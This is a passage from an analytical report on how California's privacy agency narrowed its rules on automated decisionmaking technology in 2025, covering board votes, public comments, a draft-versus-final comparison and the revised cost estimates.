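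Urban saw an advantage in starting with a broad draft. She called the estimate "kind of the highest cost that we're likely to have", because she did not expect the board to agree to anything broader. She meant that narrower rules would cost less than the draft; the economists could still have underestimated the cost of the draft itself. She recalled that the board had substantially revised its previous package after the first round of formal comments. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber replied that comments on that revised version had changed nothing of substance, so businesses could expect only one real chance to influence the text.

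Le moved to begin formal rulemaking and Jeffrey Worthe, another board member, seconded. The motion passed 4–1, with Mactaggart opposed. Liebert voted yes but reserved the right to reject the final rules if the board had not dealt with the business community's concerns.

### What supporters told the agency

Supporters of the rules also submitted comments. A January 7 email in the CPPA's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) urged the agency to adopt them because "unaccountable algorithms" increasingly influenced housing, education and employment. The writer wanted protection from discrimination and from companies that scrape personal data. Another person sent the same wording the next morning, so the emails probably came from an organized campaign. They show which harms worried supporters but do not document particular cases.

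Consumer Reports (2025) listed its own February comments alongside those of ACLU California Action and joint comments from EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America. Labor groups also took part. A coalition that said it represented hundreds of thousands of workers and consumers sent recommendations on January 9. In a later letter published by EPIC (2025), the coalition said it had spent two years gathering evidence from workers and summarizing academic research, and that the agency had adopted none of those recommendations.

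The harms in the emails also bear on the dispute over authority, because discrimination in hiring or housing is a civil rights problem as much as a privacy problem. CalChamber pointed out that the state's Civil Rights Department was already working on rules for automated hiring. Supporters could answer that the CCPA's definition of profiling includes predictions about a person's work, health and finances. That definition is a stronger argument for letting people see and refuse such predictions than for making businesses test their software for discrimination.

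## How the rules were narrowed and what that did to their cost

The agency had received 630 comments, totaling 1,664 pages, when the first comment period closed on February 19, 2025, according to the law firm WSGR. One was a letter from 18 members of the California Legislature, who wrote that Proposition 24 gave the agency no authority over AI and asked the board to redraft all the rules to lower their cost. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, later confirmed that CalChamber had drafted the letter. CalChamber declined to say whether it was involved.

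The letter still mattered because its signers vote on California's laws, but it was not independent support for CalChamber's legal argument. It also overstated the cost by listing an average of $1.0 billion a year for ten years on top of $3.5 billion in the first year, when the average already included the first year. The later years averaged about $0.7 billion each.

### The April meeting and the governor's letter

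The board reviewed the comments on April 4. Mactaggart said opponents had supplied "very explicit blueprints" for a constitutional challenge. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quotes his warning that if the board passed the rules, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". He asked for a staff report on six possible legal weaknesses. The board did not vote on his request, because a report could have compromised the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, but staff agreed to look into the free speech questions.

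Staff offered three new definitions of ADMT. The broadest covered software that merely assisted a human decision, and the narrowest, which was close to what CalChamber wanted, covered only software that made decisions alone. The board chose the middle option, which covered software that "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking. According to WSGR, the board also agreed to shorten the list of significant decisions and to drop first-party advertising, but it asked for examples before deciding about profiling at work and in public places.

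Laird explained that if the board missed its November 2025 deadline, significantly modified rules would need a new public notice, a new impact assessment and another 45 days of comments. Urban urged her colleagues to finish in time. The deadline gave members who would have preferred stronger rules a reason to accept weaker ones.

Governor Newsom wrote to the board on April 23 that the rules could "create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He added that the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, said the letter repeated "a lot of the industry talking points". The letter cannot explain the board's choice of a narrower definition, which came almost three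 weeks earlier. But Newsom also wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with the agency's staff for a year, so his influence may have begun well before the letter.

### From the May text to the final vote

On April 30, the day before the next meeting, staff posted a new text that narrowed the rules further than the board had in April. It dropped behavioral advertising altogether, and profiling at work or in public and training systems would no longer trigger the ADMT article. Shaikh told the board that it could put these uses back, according to the CPPA's *Board Meeting* (2025). The board voted 5–0 to release the narrower text for comment, with some further edits. It accepted comments until June 2, longer than the legal minimum of 15 days, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025).

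The second round of comments led to no substantive changes, and the board adopted the text 5–0 on July 24. CalChamber's Daylami was right that businesses would get only one real chance to influence the rules, but they used it very effectively.

### The draft and the final text compared

The main changes, as set out in the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), were these:

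| Provision | Draft of November 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | ADMT included software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision | ADMT includes only software that decides without human involvement |
| Significant decisions | Included "access to" services, and covered insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Only providing or denying finance, housing, education, work or healthcare |
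| Behavioral advertising | ADMT duties and a risk assessment | Neither |
| Profiling at work, in education and in public | ADMT duties and a risk assessment | Risk assessment only, and in public only at sensitive locations such as clinics |
| Training of systems | ADMT duties and a risk assessment if the system was "capable of" certain uses | Risk assessment only, and only if the business intends such a use |
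| Artificial intelligence | Defined and mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for ADMT duties | No extra time after the rules took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The first row matters most. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This answers Urban's worry about businesses that only pretend to involve a person. Policy analysts Francis and Gluck (2025) call this a "relatively high bar" in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*.

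Removing the words "artificial intelligence" made much less difference. The agency wrote that the rules may still apply to personal information that AI processes, "whether stated expressly or not".

The new list of significant decisions also excludes most of Mactaggart's examples. Grocery deliveries no longer count. A hotel room can still count as housing, but not if the software turns a guest away only because the hotel is full or the payment failed. The CCPA's existing opt-out for advertising across different companies remains, so the rewrite mainly dropped the opt-out for a store's ads to its own customers.

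The agency deleted several protections. Businesses no longer have to test software that analyzes faces or voices for accuracy and discrimination, and they don't have to send a notice after they use ADMT to dismiss someone or cut their pay. The risk assessment article no longer bars processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, and now describes restricting or prohibiting such processing only as the goal of an assessment.

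One change went against business. The agency removed the exception that let companies refuse opt-outs from security and fraud prevention systems, because it had written that exception for the kinds of profiling it was now dropping from the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the exception back, arguing that people who opt out of fraud checks may be more likely to be "bad actors". A business can still reject an opt-out request it believes is fraudulent, or offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

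### The rejected applicant under the final rules

Whether the warehouse applicant who scored 41 has any rights under the final text depends on what the recruiter did with her application.

If the recruiter understood the score, considered it together with the applicant's materials, and had the authority to interview her anyway, the software is not ADMT, and the applicant has no right to a notice, an opt-out or an explanation. If the software automatically rejected everyone who scored below 50, the rules do apply, since hiring is still a significant decision. They would probably also apply if the recruiter opened only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 2,000, because nobody would have looked at this applicant's.

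Even then, the retailer could use the hiring exception to refuse her both an opt-out and an appeal, and the exception is now easier to meet. The retailer must still use the software only to judge applicants, and the software must work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. But it no longer has to show that it needs the software, evaluate it beforehand, or adopt policies and training to prevent errors. If she asks for an explanation, the retailer must describe the software's logic and how it used the result, but it doesn't have to tell her that she scored 41.

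The state's civil rights rules on hiring software might help her more. Francis and Gluck point out that these apply even when a person makes the final decision, as long as the software influenced it. But the rules would help her only if the software discriminated unlawfully.

### Where the savings came from

Staff told the board in May that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules by 83%, from $834 million to $143 million, and that of the whole package by 64%. Part of the 64% reduction is only a delay, because the final rules spread the first cybersecurity audits over three years.

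Ten-year totals give a better comparison. The agency estimated that the package's cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Applying the midpoint of Behnke and colleagues' range for continuing costs to the draft reproduces the agency's original total almost exactly, and so shows where the money went:

| Part of the package | Draft, ten years | Final, ten years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.20 billion | $3.44 billion | $2.76 billion |
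| ADMT rules | $2.53 billion | $0.45 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.63 billion | $0.62 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Updates to existing rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.04 billion |

The whole first-year saving on ADMT comes from covering fewer businesses. The agency estimated that the final rules would apply to 5,233 businesses, or 10% of those subject to the CCPA. The estimated cost of $143 million works out to about $27,300 per business, the same as in the draft. The agency therefore counted no saving from simpler notices or easier exceptions, which suggests that $143 million is somewhat too high if the 10% figure is right.

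LAist reported that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. That is true only if the draft covered every business under the CCPA, the highest of the economists' three scenarios. The average of those scenarios implied that the draft covered about 30,500 businesses, in which case the number fell by 83%, the same percentage as the cost.

Little evidence supports the 10% figure. Lisa Kim, who presented the estimate in May, called it preliminary and said it was the most that staff expected. She attributed the drop to the removal of behavioral advertising. But the economists had earlier estimated that this change would exempt a fifth of businesses, which would have left a cost of about $670 million. For risk assessments, the agency thought the same change would exempt just 2%. Most of the drop must therefore come from the narrower definition of ADMT, and the only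 basis the agency gave for the size of that effect was its own "knowledge and expertise". If the true figure were 20% rather than 10%, the first-year cost would be $286 million.

Part of the audit savings came from simpler reports, which the agency estimated would cut the hours for each audit by 25% and save roughly $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over ten years. The rest came from the slower start and a changed assumption. Behnke and colleagues had assumed that 10% to 50% of businesses, depending on their size, already used a recognized security framework, which makes an audit 30% quicker. The agency decided that existing law required all of them to use one. That correction lowers the estimate but doesn't reduce the cost of compliance for a business that has no such framework.

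Across the package, covering fewer businesses accounts for a little over $2 billion of the $4.9 billion fall in cost, and lighter duties account for perhaps $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. Most of the rest comes from the later deadlines and the new assumption about security frameworks.

The estimated cost of the rules halved, but the projected job shortfall in the first year fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. Estimated benefits over ten years rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the rules were weaker. The agency attributed the increase to the growing effect of the audits. A likelier reason is that the ten-year period now ran from 2028 to 2037 instead of from 2027 to 2036, which added another year of cybercrime losses projected at inflated growth rates.

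### Reactions

On the day of the final vote, CalChamber still said the rules would cause "significant harm" to the economy, and it called the agency's work a "paper-thin economic analysis". That criticism is fair for the 10% estimate, and Kim had told the board that staff had not had much time. But it does not show that the true cost is higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said ADMT costs would be "much higher" than $143 million because the rules would still reach many AI systems, but it gave no figure of its own.

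Supporters of the original draft thought the agency had conceded too much. John Davisson of EPIC called the new definition of ADMT "dangerously underinclusive". In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025), unions and advocacy groups including TechEquity Action argued that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that a person was involved. They overstated the problem by saying that even "a modicum" of human involvement would be enough to avoid coverage, because the final text sets three conditions. But their point about enforcement is strong, because an employer that decides its software is not ADMT does not have to tell workers about it under these rules, and workers may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

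Urban interrupted Kim's presentation in May to check that she had heard the 10% figure correctly. She later called it "a surprise" but said she meant neither approval nor criticism, and she voted for the narrower text both times. Worthe defended the narrower text most clearly, saying that the board could always extend the rules and "I'd rather start at a lower place than at a higher one". The agency made the same argument in its Final Statement, repeatedly describing the cuts as simplifying matters "at this time" and saying it might revisit the definitions.

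The main accounts of the vote don't report what Le thought of the final rules. LAist mentioned his departure without quoting him. TechEquity Action signed the coalition's letter, but Le did not sign it as an individual, so the group's signature does not establish his view. The board made the cuts to advertising that he had been open to in November. It also removed most of the protection for people like the rejected applicant in his example, except when no person had properly reviewed the result.

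### The position in December 2026

The Office of Administrative Law, which checks that state agencies follow the law when making rules, approved the package on September 22, 2025, and the rules took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's page on the package lists the rulemaking as complete, with no delay or amendment. The page does not cover litigation, so it does not show whether the lawsuits Mactaggart predicted have been filed.

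Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to offer notices, opt-outs and explanations. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses must submit their first risk assessment summaries by April 1, 2028. Their first audit certifications are due on the same date if they make more than $100 million a year, and one or two years later if they make less.

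The 2028 summaries will be the first test of the 10% estimate, because each business must state how many assessments it did for each type of processing, including using ADMT for significant decisions. The summaries will not include businesses that have decided, rightly or wrongly, that a person is involved enough to keep their software outside the rules.
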